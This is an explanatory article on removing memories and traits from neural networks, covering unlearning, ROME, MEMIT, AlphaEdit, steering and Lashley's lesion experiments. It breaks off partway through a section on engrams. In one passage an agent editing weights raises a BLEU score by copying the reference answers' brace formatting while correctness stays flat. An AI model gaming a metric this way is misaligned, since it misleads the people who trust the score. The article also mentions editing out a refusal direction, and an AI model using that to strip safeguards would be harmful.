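# Can Memories and Attitudes Be Cut Out of an AI System Without Destroying the Rest?

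## What it means to remove something from a trained network

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large collection of numbers, which are set by training, not by hand. Language models, the networks behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, predict text. Whatever a model has learned, from the name of a novelist to a habit of flattering people, is stored in these numbers, and people sometimes want part of it removed. A songwriter may object that a chatbot recites her lyrics, or a private person may want his address deleted. A developer may find that a model has learned how to make a weapon, or has become dishonest after a bad round of training. The research field that deals with such requests is called machine unlearning. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, trace much of its growth to the right to erasure in European data protection law and to copyright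 suits such as the one The New York Times brought against OpenAI and Microsoft.

Removing information from a database is as simple as finding its row and deleting it. A neural network has no rows, and researchers disagree about whether it has anything equivalent.

### The parts of a language model

A language model takes in text and returns a probability for every token (a word or a piece of a word) that might come next. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example of "So long and thanks for", after which "all" is likely and "of" is not. The program writes a reply by picking a likely token, adding it to the text and running the model again.

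A network's weights, or parameters, are the numbers it learns during training. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion of them. They stay fixed while people use the model. Activations are the temporary values that the network computes for each input, through multiplications and additions that use the weights.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design from 2017. A transformer turns each token of the input into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in an earlier draft of their textbook, give a range of 12 to 96 or more layers. Each layer has two main parts. The attention heads carry information from one token to another. In "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired", a head adds information from "chicken" to the vector for "it". The head scores how well each earlier token matches and adds a weighted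 share of each. The feed-forward block then processes each token's vector separately, using two large grids of weights. Both parts add their results to the token's vector, so the final vector is a sum of contributions from all the layers. In the original transformer, each layer has about 2.1 million weights in its feed-forward block and about one million in its attention heads, so most of the room for storage is in the feed-forward blocks.

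Training is a guessing game with corrections. The model reads text, predicts the next token, and the training program works out a loss, a number that grows as the model gives less probability to the token that really came next. Calculus then yields, for every weight, the direction in which a small change would have lowered the loss, and the program moves all the weights one small step that way:

θ ← θ − η ∇ℓ(x; θ)

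Here θ stands for all the weights together, x for the example, ℓ for the loss and η for the step size. (In practice the program averages over a batch of examples before it changes the weights.) The rule doesn't assign the new item to a particular place. Every weight that contributed to the prediction changes slightly, and the next example changes many of the same weights again. Llama 3.1 405B was trained this way on more than 15 trillion tokens. By the end, each weight is the result of a vast number of tiny corrections, and there is no record of which correction came from which text.

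After this first stage, pretraining, developers train the model on smaller and more selective material: examples of instructions and good answers, pairs of answers of which people prefer one, and problems with checkable solutions. These later stages also work by making small changes to the weights. Two of Jurafsky and Martin's examples show how different the things learned this way can be. A model can learn who wrote "A Room of One's Own" from sentences that name Virginia Woolf as its author, and it can learn to treat professors as men from many sentences in which a professor is "he". The training rule handles the fact and the prejudice identically.

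### Four things that go by the name of memory

*AI Meets Brain* (2025), a survey of memory in brains and machines, sorts a language model's memory by where it is held: in the parameters, in the text the model is currently processing, or in storage outside the network. The survey treats memory in the parameters as one kind, but for removal it helps to separate facts from passages stored word for word.

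A model can store a fact without storing any sentence that states it. It may have seen Woolf named as a book's author in a thousand wordings and be unable to reproduce any of them. But models can also memorize text word for word. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025), researchers gave models 50-token passages from books and computed the probability of the exact next 50 tokens. The amount memorized varied greatly across the 200 books and 14 models tested. Llama 3 70B and Llama 3.1 70B appear to have memorized most of several books, including a few in full.

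Such books must be exceptions, because a network doesn't have room to memorize most of what it reads. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) separated what a network holds about its particular training texts from what it has learned about language and the world. They trained hundreds of transformers with up to 1.5 billion parameters and estimated a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter. The networks memorized until that capacity was full; after that, memorization of individual texts fell and general learning took over. If the figure carried over to Llama 3.1 405B, which is far bigger than anything they trained, the model could hold about 1.5 trillion bits, or a tenth of a bit for each token it read. A network with so little capacity per token has to reuse the same structure for many things, so removing one thing may damage others.

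The text of the current conversation is a third kind of memory. It is held in the context and the activations, and it can teach the model a new task without changing any weights. Jurafsky and Martin point out that whatever the model learned this way is lost when the conversation ends.

Finally, notes can be kept in an outside store, such as files, a database or a record of what the user likes. A search program fetches the relevant entries and pastes them into the context. *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a fetched note as having a "dual identity", since it is both outside memory and part of the conversation. Han, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Remember*, compared these arrangements and found that outside stores are best for deleting items and recording the deletion, while memory inside the network is worst. Some repairs exploit this, but clearing one place does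 not clear the others. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, warn that an item can survive in a cache, an index or an assistant's saved notes after a developer has dealt with the network, and can return from there.

The dispute about whether memories come apart concerns the weights.

### What an attitude is in such a system

Here, an attitude is a lasting disposition that shows across many situations, such as a value, a preference, or a character trait like caution or a taste for flattery. The word does not imply that the system feels anything. Philosophers use a narrower notion, the propositional attitude, whose standard examples are belief and desire. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) distinguishes two forms of it. An occurrent attitude is currently active, and in a neural network the activations would encode it.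 A dispositional attitude is inactive most of the time and needs something to trigger it. A model's dishonesty, if it has any, is mostly dispositional, so it may leave no trace during a conversation about an unrelated topic such as bread.

Asking the model about itself does not help much. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) collected models' descriptions of themselves and people's ratings of how the models behaved. All 25 models rejected a deferential description of themselves. Among nine models examined more closely, self-ratings were either unrelated or inversely related to the human ratings on every trait except verbosity. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) found that, within single models, higher self-ratings on several traits went with less of the behaviour in test situations. *The Personality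 Illusion* (2025) suggests that current training for good conduct mainly shapes surface output, but its four behavioural tasks are limited evidence for such a broad claim. All three studies support the narrower finding that self-description is a poor guide to conduct.

So the evidence has to come from behaviour over many situations, or from the activations. A simple recipe for the latter appears in *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026), where the trait is altruism and the model is Qwen 2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba. The researchers collected pairs of answers to the same question, one meant to be altruistic and one not. A second model scored every answer for altruism from 0 to 100, and the researchers kept the pairs in which the altruistic answer reached 50 and its partner did not. For each answer they averaged the activations at a given layer over all its tokens. Then they subtracted:

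v = (1/|S|) Σ (Pᵢ − Nᵢ)

S is the set of pairs, and Pᵢ and Nᵢ are the activations for the altruistic answer and the other answer in pair i. The result, v, is a direction in activation space that points from less altruism to more. Researchers call such a direction a feature when it stands for a concept or a trait. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) uses the same kind of subtraction, starting from a list of 240 traits, to find directions for being speculative, dramatic, acerbic and so on.

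The answers are sorted by scores that judge behaviour, so the direction v can be no better than the judge. It also includes anything else that differs between the two groups of answers. Labels on features in general deserve some suspicion. *The Story So Far*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a feature that researchers took to mean "God" but that might respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text.

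According to *AI Wellbeing* (2025), many philosophers who identify mental states with dispositions hold that we cannot say what a belief disposes someone to do without mentioning desires, or what a desire disposes them to do without mentioning beliefs. For example, a person who believes it will rain takes an umbrella only if she wants to stay dry. If these philosophers are right, an attitude cannot be fully defined on its own. The weights behind it could still be separate, since two things can depend on each other in their definitions and have separate mechanisms.

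### Spread out is not the same as tangled

Storage is distributed when many weights together hold one item. Two items are entangled when they share structure in the network, so that changing one tends to change the other. Distributed storage does not imply entanglement, though people often assume it does.

One answer can be removed from a network without changing another, even when both depend on every weight. Suppose a network has two weights, 4 and 2, and answers a question by multiplying each weight by an input and adding the results. Question A has inputs (1, 1), so its answer is 4 + 2 = 6. Question B has inputs (1, −1), so its answer is 4 − 2 = 2. Setting either weight to zero makes the answer to B wrong and only reduces the answer to A to 2 or 4. Subtracting 3 from each weight leaves weights of 1 and −1, which reduces the answer to A to 0 and keeps the answer to B at 2.

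A third question, C, has the input (2, 1) and initially gets the answer 10. The same edit changes that answer to 1. C relies heavily on the combination of weights that produced A, so the two are entangled. Weights of 10 and −10 would keep C at 10 and A at 0, but they would change B from 2 to 20. No setting of the two weights keeps A at 0, B at 2 and C at 10.

Real networks have much more room because they have billions of weights, but they also hold far more items, and their layers do more than add. Features can likewise share neurons while lying along separate directions, an arrangement that *Tracing Thought in Language Models* calls superposition. Experiments are needed to determine whether a given memory in a given model is more like B or more like C.

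### Removal, suppression and what should stay

Removing information takes it out of the network, while suppressing it only stops it from showing. A developer who trains a model to answer "I don't know" to every question about a novel has suppressed the model's knowledge of the novel but may not have removed any of it.

Researchers usually judge removal by comparing the network with an ideal model, one trained from scratch on everything except the unwanted texts. Training a large model again for each request costs far too much, so researchers look for shortcuts. Ren and colleagues write p* for the outputs of the ideal model and pᵤ for the outputs of the model after unlearning, and define the task as making the distance between pᵤ and p* as small as possible. Because this definition compares only outputs, a model could match the ideal on every question anyone tries while the information remained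 untouched in its weights. Xu and colleagues therefore reserve the term "exact unlearning" for procedures that yield the same distribution of weights as retraining would.

*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) distinguishes three levels of unlearning. At the first, the model stops producing the material under ordinary prompts. At the second, the knowledge inside the model is weaker but still present. At the third, the model behaves as if it had never trained on the data. The survey places most methods that adjust weights using gradients at the first level and calls the third an open challenge for large models. The level needed depends on the purpose. Ren and colleagues suggest that a filter for harmful knowledge may need only suppression, whereas data protection law may demand removal.

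In practice a developer works with two collections of material. The forget set is what should go and the retain set is what should stay. Many methods train on both at once and minimize a sum:

L = L_forget + λ L_retain

The first term falls as the model gets worse on the forget set. In the simplest version, it is the ordinary training loss with its sign reversed. The second term is low when the model performs as well as before on the retain set, and λ sets the weight of this term. Collateral damage is the loss of knowledge or skill that the developer meant to keep.

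Both the forget set and the retain set are hard to draw up in practice. According to *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025), a request to forget a person usually becomes a request to forget texts about that person, which somebody has to collect. Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026), in *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, studied requests to stop reproducing songs and books, where the relevant quotations and near-copies are scattered through trillions of tokens. Forget sets that they built by matching words or exact strings often led to weak suppression, and the choice of texts also affected what else the model lost. The retain set should contain every fact unrelated to the target, which is more than anyone can list. Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, describe tests that miss target knowledge that resurfaces when someone rephrases the question,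 and that also miss damage to unrelated knowledge because they include too few questions about it.

Removing an attitude is harder to define than removing a memory. No one can point to a set of documents that taught a model to flatter, so it is unclear which documents should be left out of the ideal model's training data.

The two main questions are whether the target can be removed at all and what else is lost with it. A method can succeed completely on one and fail completely on the other. Setting every weight to zero removes any memory, but it also destroys everything else the network learned. Having the network politely refuse to discuss a memory does almost no damage, but leaves the memory in place.

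Researchers who are optimistic about editing think memories and attitudes have identifiable places or directions in the network, so carefully editing one leaves the rest nearly unchanged. Others think the network as a whole carries what it has learned, so no piece can be removed alone and a deep fault can be fixed only by replacing the system. A third view is that separability is a matter of degree. It depends on how the network learned the item, and developers can increase it by training for it.

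## The view that memories and attitudes can be located and edited

The optimistic view starts from the idea that each of a transformer's feed-forward blocks, which together hold most of its weights, works like a lookup table, where a description of a subject retrieves what the network has learned about it. If this is right, an editor can change one entry without changing the others.

### Feed-forward blocks as key-value memories

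The claim goes back to Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. A key-value memory is a table that returns a value when someone presents the matching key. Geva and colleagues treat each row kᵢ of a feed-forward block's first grid of weights as a key and the matching row vᵢ of the second grid as its value. For a token with the vector x, the block computes (apart from a constant)

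y = Σᵢ max(0, x · kᵢ) vᵢ

The product x · kᵢ is large when x points the same way as the key. It determines how much of the value vᵢ the block adds to the token's vector, and a negative product counts as zero.

The formula describes any such block, so it doesn't show whether the keys and values mean anything. Geva and colleagues took a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles and sampled 160 of its 65,536 keys. For each key, they found the 25 sentence openings in the training text that matched it best, and graduate students looked for patterns in them. The students found at least one for every key. A key in the first layer matched text ending in "substitutes", and one in the last layer matched text about television shows.

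The values were harder to interpret. The researchers converted each value into a prediction of the next word and compared it with the word that followed in the key's best example. In the upper layers, the two matched up to 3.5% of the time, which is low but well above the 0.0004% expected from random guessing.

An ordinary input activates hundreds of keys in a layer at once. In at least 68% of cases, the next word that the block ranked highest was not ranked highest by any single value. A fact therefore need not be stored in one row, and later editing methods look for it in a combination of many rows. Researchers still study the rows themselves. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares their interpretability with that of sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to pick features out of activations, and finds them almost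 equal.

### Causal tracing

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) looked for where a network recalls a particular fact. Their method, causal tracing, runs a sentence such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" through the network several times. The model should complete this sentence with "Seattle".

On the clean run, the researchers save every activation. On the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle" before the first layer, so that the model can no longer tell which building the sentence is about, and the probability of "Seattle" falls. Then they repeat the corrupted run, but at one token and one layer they put back the saved activation from the clean run and let the rest of the computation continue. The indirect effect of that activation is the probability it recovers:

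IE = P(Seattle, corrupted but with one activation restored) − P(Seattle, corrupted)

Repeating this for every token and layer gives a map of where the answer depends on what.

The researchers averaged such maps over 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion weights, completes correctly. Noise cut the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring a single activation at the last token of the subject ("Needle"), around layer 15 of 48, recovered 8.7 percentage points, almost half the loss. Restoring only the feed-forward blocks' contributions at that token, over ten neighbouring layers, recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring only the attention heads' contributions recovered 1.6.

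In another control, the researchers restored an early activation as before but kept the feed-forward blocks at that token fixed at their corrupted outputs. The early activation then lost its effect, so it must have worked through the feed-forward blocks above it.

Meng and colleagues inferred from this that feed-forward blocks in the middle layers add what the network has learned about the Space Needle to the vector of the subject's last token. In their account, attention heads in later layers then carry the city to the end of the sentence, where the model makes its prediction. Some prompts differed from this average pattern. For "Windows Media Player", the decisive token was "Windows", presumably because it already identifies the manufacturer.

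### Deriving the rank-one edit

Tracing shows where activations matter, but a lasting repair has to change weights. To make such a repair, Meng and colleagues kept the idea of keys and values but applied it to whole vectors. Their key k is the full list of match scores from the first grid, and their value v is the full vector that the second grid returns. If W is the second grid, then Wk = v. Kohonen and Anderson described such grids in 1972 as linear associative memories, each of which holds many key-value pairs at once. If the keys are the columns of a matrix K and the values are the columns of V, W is the grid that brings WK as close as possible to V.

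The way neural networks are ordinarily trained gives some reason to expect that memories and attitudes can be located and edited. According to *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022), any linear layer trained by gradient descent can be written as a memory of its training examples. Each training step adds the product of an error vector and an input vector to the layer's grid of weights, so the past inputs act as keys and the error vectors as values.

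Suppose an editor wants a new grid Ŵ that returns the value v\* for the key k\* and disturbs the existing pairs as little as possible:

minimize ‖ŴK − V‖² subject to Ŵk\* = v\*

Before the edit, W is the best fit to the existing pairs, which means that WKKᵀ = VKᵀ. (The raised T turns a matrix on its side, so that its rows become columns.) Under the new condition, the equation for the best fit gains one term:

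ŴKKᵀ = VKᵀ + Λk\*ᵀ

Λ is a vector still to be found. Subtracting the old equation from the new one removes V. With M = KKᵀ, this leaves (Ŵ − W)M = Λk\*ᵀ, and multiplying by the inverse of M gives the edit:

Ŵ = W + Λ(M⁻¹k\*)ᵀ

The condition Ŵk\* = v\* then fixes Λ:

Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((M⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

The top of the fraction is the difference between the output the editor wants and the output the grid gives now. M records which directions the existing keys use most, and its inverse turns the edit away from them. V no longer appears in the formula, so the editor doesn't need a list of what else the grid holds. The researchers estimate M by running Wikipedia text through the model. The added term is one column vector times one row vector, which is called a rank-one matrix, so the method is named Rank-One Model Editing, or ROME.

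The two-weight network from the previous section had weights (4, 2), and the aim was to change its answer to question A, whose key is (1, 1), from 6 to 0. If the existing keys are spread equally across all directions, M makes no difference and the formula gives an update of (−3, −3), the same edit as before. Question B keeps its answer because its key, (1, −1), is at right angles to A's.

Suppose M comes from the keys of B and the entangled question C. The formula yields weights of 2.8 and −2.8. A's answer becomes 0, but B's rises from 2 to 5.6 and C's falls from 10 to 2.8. ROME keeps the total squared error as small as possible while making A's answer 0, but B's and C's answers are still badly wrong because it can't separate keys that overlap. Its advocates rely on real grids having thousands of dimensions, which give keys for different subjects more room to differ.

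An edit of this kind usually changes every number in the grid, but in a single pattern. The optimistic view therefore doesn't require each memory to have its own weights. Its proponents accept that storage is distributed but deny that entanglement is severe.

### Moving the Eiffel Tower to Rome

The best-known example is an edit that makes GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edit usually changes the second grid of weights in layer 6.

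The editor first needs a key for the tower. Meng and colleagues put "Eiffel Tower" after 50 short random strings of text, record the match scores at the last token each time and average them. The average, k\*, represents the tower regardless of the text before its name.

To find the new value, the editor replaces the block's output at that token with a trial vector and adjusts the vector by gradient descent until the model completes "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of" with "Rome". A second term in the loss keeps the model's continuations of "Eiffel Tower is a" close to what they were, so that the model still treats the Eiffel Tower as a tower. The finished vector is v\*. The weights change only when the editor uses the formula to write the pair (k\*, v\*) into the grid.

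The training prompt was a single sentence about a city, but the edit also changed the model's responses to other prompts. On the project's web page, Meng and colleagues show the edited model treating the tower as a place in Rome when the prompt is about travelling there from Berlin, and suggesting Roman sights when the prompt asks what is nearby. *But is it really in Rome*, a post on the forum LessWrong about the method's limits, quotes an output that puts the tower "right across from St Peter's Basilica". The method's inventors see these effects as the difference between knowing a fact and saying it, since a model that had only learned to repeat the sentence would not have changed its answers about travel and nearby sights.

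"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" tested its editing method, ROME, on CounterFact, a collection of 21,919 false statements, each with rewordings and with questions about similar subjects whose answers should not change. After single edits to GPT-2 XL, the model rated the false answer more probable than the true one in 100% of cases, and in 96.4% when the question was reworded. On similar subjects it still rated the true answer more probable 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before the edit. For instance, after an edit that changed the physicist Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model credited him with the first vaccine but still gave the physicist Robert Millikan's field as astronomy. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer also scored 100% on the edited statements, but it cut the score on similar subjects to 40.4%.

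Edits also worked best at the last token of the subject in the middle layers, the region tracing had identified. The inventors took this to confirm that they had found where the model stores facts, but *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) later found that tracing does not predict where edits work.

ROME treats "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" as separate associations, so changing both takes two edits. It also replaces facts, whereas a person who makes a deletion request wants them removed. The same algebra would work for deletion if v\* favoured no particular answer, but the editor would have to find every key that leads to the fact.

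*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) applies the formula to Mamba, a language model that isn't a transformer, by treating several of its grids as associative memories. A rank-one edit leaves a recognizable mark, which *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) uses to identify the edited layer and the kind of fact that was changed, with the aim of undoing the edit.

### From one fact to thousands

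ROME was a research tool for single facts, and it breaks down when someone applies it over and over. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, adapted it to large batches. Their method, MEMIT, drops the condition that the grid must return each new value exactly. It minimizes the total squared error over old and new pairs together, which gives

Δ = RK₁ᵀ(M + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

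Δ is the change to the grid, the columns of K₁ are the keys of all the facts to be changed, and R holds the difference between the wanted and current outputs for each fact. The researchers scale M to set how much the old memories count. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) points out that ROME and MEMIT pursue the same goal, ROME with a strict condition and MEMIT with a compromise.

MEMIT also spreads the change across several layers. In GPT-J it edits layers 3 to 8, starting from the lowest, and each layer contributes a roughly equal part. It recomputes the activations after each step because editing one layer changes the input to the layers above. Editing a batch of 10,000 facts took 7.4 hours, or about 2.7 seconds per fact.

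MEMIT only weighs old memories against new ones. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, wanted a guarantee. They collect keys for knowledge that should stay, from 100,000 facts in Wikipedia, as the columns of a matrix K₀. Then they work out which directions these keys leave unused, and a projection matrix P strips from the edit everything outside those directions. Since PK₀ = 0, the old outputs can't change:

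(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀

In the two-weight network, protecting only question B leaves the direction (1, 1) free, so AlphaEdit can apply the edit to A unchanged. Protecting C as well leaves no free direction, so AlphaEdit could not change anything. In real models, keys use almost every direction at least a little, so AlphaEdit counts a direction as free if its use falls below a small threshold, which makes the guarantee approximate.

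Both papers used CounterFact. The last column gives the share of questions about similar subjects on which the model still preferred the true answer after editing. The score before editing is in brackets.

| Method | Model | Edits | New answer preferred | Same, reworded question | Similar subjects kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | GPT-J | 10,000, one by one | 50.2% | 50.4% | 50.2% (83.5%) |
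| MEMIT | GPT-J | 10,000 at once | 98.9% | 88.6% | 73.7% (83.5%) |
| MEMIT | Llama 3 8B | 2,000 in succession | 65.7% | 64.7% | 51.6% (89.5%) |
| AlphaEdit | Llama 3 8B | 2,000 in succession | 98.9% | 94.2% | 67.9% (89.5%) |

AlphaEdit is clearly better than MEMIT when edits arrive in succession, as in a product that receives new requests every week. But the score for similar subjects still fell by more than 20 points. The projection protects the keys in the sample, while the test uses subjects chosen because they are similar to the edited ones. Suresh and Hariharan (2026) obtained nearly the same scores in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, but found that performance declined after about 5,000 edits.

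### Traits as directions

For attitudes, the parallel claim is that many traits correspond to single directions in the activations. Once researchers have found a direction v for a trait, by the subtraction described earlier, they can add it while the model runs, a practice known as steering:

h ← h + αv

Here h is a token's vector at some layer, and α sets the strength of the edit. A positive α should increase the trait, and a negative one should reduce it. To remove the trait entirely, researchers subtract the part of h that lies along v. *Do We Really Need an LLM for Weight-Space Programming?* (2026) lists refusal, the tendency to decline requests, among the behaviours that researchers have edited this way, and others report directions for whole personas.

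Steering leaves the weights alone, so the trait returns as soon as someone switches it off. But an editor can build the subtraction into the weights. If v has length 1, the change

W ← W − v(vᵀW)

stops a grid from adding anything along v, whatever the input. ThinkEdit, which the same paper describes, works with a similar idea. It edits the output weights of attention heads along a direction that separates short from long reasoning, in order to cure a model of reasoning too briefly.

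Facts and traits can both be described in terms of keys and values. A feed-forward block adds a value to the token's vector when the input matches a key. In the Eiffel Tower edit, the key is narrow and the value points towards Rome. For an attitude, the key would have to be broad enough to cover every situation in which the attitude shows. *CounterMoral* (2026) applies ROME to moral judgements, taking the key from the last token of the phrase that names an action, where the original method used the subject of a fact. The comparison leaves a gap in the argument for surgery, because strengthening a behaviour by pushing along v does not show that the model has no other way to produce it.

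### Agents that edit weights

In November 2026, Takehi, Teoh, Zhang and Khattab at MIT reported in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* that leading language models can read and rewrite another network's weights directly, without an optimizer, which they call weight-space programming. In their main example, the editing model examined Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small model that kept getting stuck in loops while reasoning, and changed 131,072 of its 0.8 billion weights, or 0.016%. The small model's accuracy on the mathematics test MATH-500 rose from 7.9% to 48.1%, and it also became better at following instructions.

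This is close to ideal for advocates of surgery, since a tiny edit fixed one fault with no visible harm. The editing model's contribution is less certain. The experiment had no comparison with random edits of the same size, and *A Bias in Disguise* (2026) reports that tiny edits found by ordinary gradient methods also stop the loops.

Koltcov, Ignatenko and colleagues (2026) supplied the missing controls in *Scalpel and Brush*. They gave an agent running on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash full access to the weights of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct and asked it to raise the model's BLEU score on differential equations. BLEU measures how closely an answer's notation matches a reference answer. In three independent runs, the agent changed at most 0.0084% of the weights. BLEU rose by 24 to 32% on unseen second-order equations and by a factor of 1.8 to 2.5 on equations with polynomial right-hand sides. Random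 edits of the same size in the same places had almost no effect.

The share of correct solutions did not rise. The agent had noticed that the reference answers put subscripts in braces and had taught the model to do the same. This is still a rather good test of targeted editing, because the edit changed a writing habit that instructions in the prompt had failed to change. Each of the three runs did it differently. One adjusted 64 columns of feed-forward weights in layers 15 and 19, and another changed just two rows of the table that represents tokens, 3,072 weights in all. The third trained a detector on 85 neurons in layer 27 and wrote a steering direction into their weights, so that it acts only when a brace is due. The habit is therefore easy to control, but since edits in three separate places changed it, it is unlikely to be stored in just one.

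On a second task, sorting short comments by emotion, the average score over seven emotions rose from 0.100 to between 0.396 and 0.451 on test data, on a scale from 0 to 1. When Koltcov and colleagues wrote a standard statistical classifier into the rows the agent had chosen, they got 0.424. The agent's main contribution was therefore finding where to edit and what form the edit should take.

Another experiment fits the key-value account well. In *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026), leading models edited weaker ones, and their sparsest edits were key-value changes to a few feed-forward units. Completed edits matched fine-tuning, so the paper concludes that the approach "adds legibility, not accuracy". Legibility is useful for repair because a developer can inspect a change of a few thousand weights.

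Agents are still unreliable at reading and editing weights. In *WeightBench*, Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi (2026) gave agents 42 tasks in reading, fixing and writing weights. The best agents could read small networks and write working control programs for them, but could not yet patch language models or tell an impossible edit from a difficult one. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* adds that an agent may find a successful edit by trial and error without understanding the network, in which case the success is weak evidence that the agent has located anything in it.

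### What the view predicts

If memories are entries and attitudes are directions, a good edit should change few weights and have narrow effects. Changing the stored location of the Eiffel Tower should not change that of the Louvre, and removing a tendency to flatter should not affect the model's politeness or arithmetic. If an edit does cause damage, better keys or a better projection should reduce it.

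The change should also last. A reworded question should not recover the old memory, and brief further training on related text should not restore it faster than the network would learn something new. If the old answer returns quickly, the edit has only suppressed the memory.

Finally, repair should be fast. MEMIT takes 2.7 seconds per fact, far less than retraining a large model. Editing should stay fast as models grow, because the editor changes only a few grids of weights and doesn't reprocess the trillions of tokens used in training.

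## The view that what is learned is held by the whole network

Critics of this picture doubt that a network has separate entries to edit. Their doubt rests on two claims that people often confuse. Holism of storage is the claim that every weight helps store many items, so no part of the network stores only one. Holism of content is the claim that a belief's links to other beliefs make it the belief it is.

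Storage can be holistic without content being holistic, and vice versa. Someone who writes each belief on its own card has stored them separately, even if no card makes sense without the rest. A network trained on a list of random telephone numbers may spread every number over all its weights, though the numbers are unrelated. If storage is holistic, removing one item may damage others on any subject. If content is holistic, removing one belief damages related beliefs, even when each is stored on its own card.

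### Lashley's rats

The evidence on storage begins with experiments on animals' brains. In the nineteenth century, the French physiologist Pierre Flourens cut away parts of these brains and reported that lost faculties returned at the same time. "If one faculty reappears, they all reappear," he wrote, and he considered each lobe of the brain a single organ.

For decades, the American psychologist Karl Lashley removed pieces of rats' cortex, the outer layer of the brain, and measured how well the animals learned or remembered. W. W. Norton's *Memory and the Equipotentiality Debate* quotes two principles he drew from the results. Equipotentiality is the apparent capacity of any intact part of a functional area to take over memory functions lost with another part. Mass action means that performance of a complex function falls in proportion to the extent of the damage.

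His largest data set dates from the 1930s. Lashley and Wiley, in *Studies of Cerebral Function in Learning*, operated on 127 rats and compared them with 60 intact ones. Each rat learned one of four mazes, with 4 to 16 blind alleys, and nearly all then went on to a fifth maze with 8 blind alleys. A rat made five runs a day until it completed ten in a row without an error or reached a fixed limit. The table gives the average number of errors in the fifth maze, leaving out the first run.

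| Share of cortex removed | Average errors |
|---|---|
| None | 33 |
| Under 10% | 53 |
| 10–19% | 143 |
| 20–29% | 293 |
| 30–39% | 449 |
| 40–49% | 964 |
| 50% or more | 950 |

The last two rows rest on few animals. Over the whole range, the best-fitting curve of its type was

E = 38.39 e^(0.0698 L)

where E is the number of errors and L the percentage of cortex removed. On this curve the errors double with roughly every further 10% of the cortex. Earlier studies had hinted at a threshold of 15 to 20%, below which damage did little, but Lashley and Wiley found none.

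They also picked out rats whose damage lay mostly in one area, with about 16% of the cortex gone in each group. Damage to the areas for movement, touch or vision led to similar numbers of errors, between 154 and 173. Damage to the auditory area led to only 92, so the areas were not fully interchangeable. Individual rats varied far more than the averages suggest. Rat 104 lost 19.9% of its cortex and made 468 errors, while rat 105 lost 21.3% and made 9, fewer than the average intact rat.

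These animals learned their mazes after surgery, so the experiment measured their ability to learn rather than the survival of a memory. Testing storage requires training the animal before surgery. Lashley had done that too, with less uniform results. The correlation between the extent of the damage and the loss of the trained habit was 0.51 for a maze with eight blind alleys and zero for a maze with one.

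The most telling comparison comes from an earlier paper in the same series, *Studies of Cerebral Function in Learning* (Lashley, 1926), which tested rats with damage at the back of the cortex on a simple visual habit, telling light from darkness. In rats that had learned the habit before surgery, the correlation between damage and loss of the habit was 0.72. In rats that first met the task after surgery, the correlation between damage and difficulty in learning was only 0.08. Damage could therefore remove the habit without removing the ability to learn it.

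The maze was a poor task for locating a single memory. Dewey (2007), in an online psychology textbook, objects that a rat can find its way by many kinds of cue, so if it loses one kind it still has the others. A maze habit may be several memories, each fairly local but stored in a different place, and lesion experiments that test them all together would make the habit look evenly spread. Dewey adds that Lashley assumed there was only one type of memory trace.

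Lashley's conclusion was narrower than the whole-brain view he is known for. According to *Fifty years since Lashley's In search of the Engram* (2001), his 1950 summary article held that memories are distributed within functional areas of the cortex.

### Cells that belong to one memory

Newer methods can pick out the cells that took part in one experience, which a surgeon's knife can't. In *Heroes of the Engram*, Josselyn, Köhler and Frankland (2017) attribute the word "engram", meaning the physical trace of a memory, to the German scholar Richard Semon in 1904. They credit the current revival of engram research to tools that act on particular cells and circuits.

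Liu, Ramirez and colleagues (2012) used mice with an artificial genetic switch that makes strongly active nerve cells produce a light-sensitive protein, but only while a certain drug is absent from the mouse's food. The researchers withdrew the drug, gave the mouse a mild shock in one box, and restored the drug. The protein now labelled the cells of the hippocampus that had been active during the shock. Later they put the mouse in a different box, where nothing bad had happened, and shone light on the labelled cells. The mouse froze, as frightened mice do. In control mice, shining light on cells labelled during a harmless experience did not cause this freezing.

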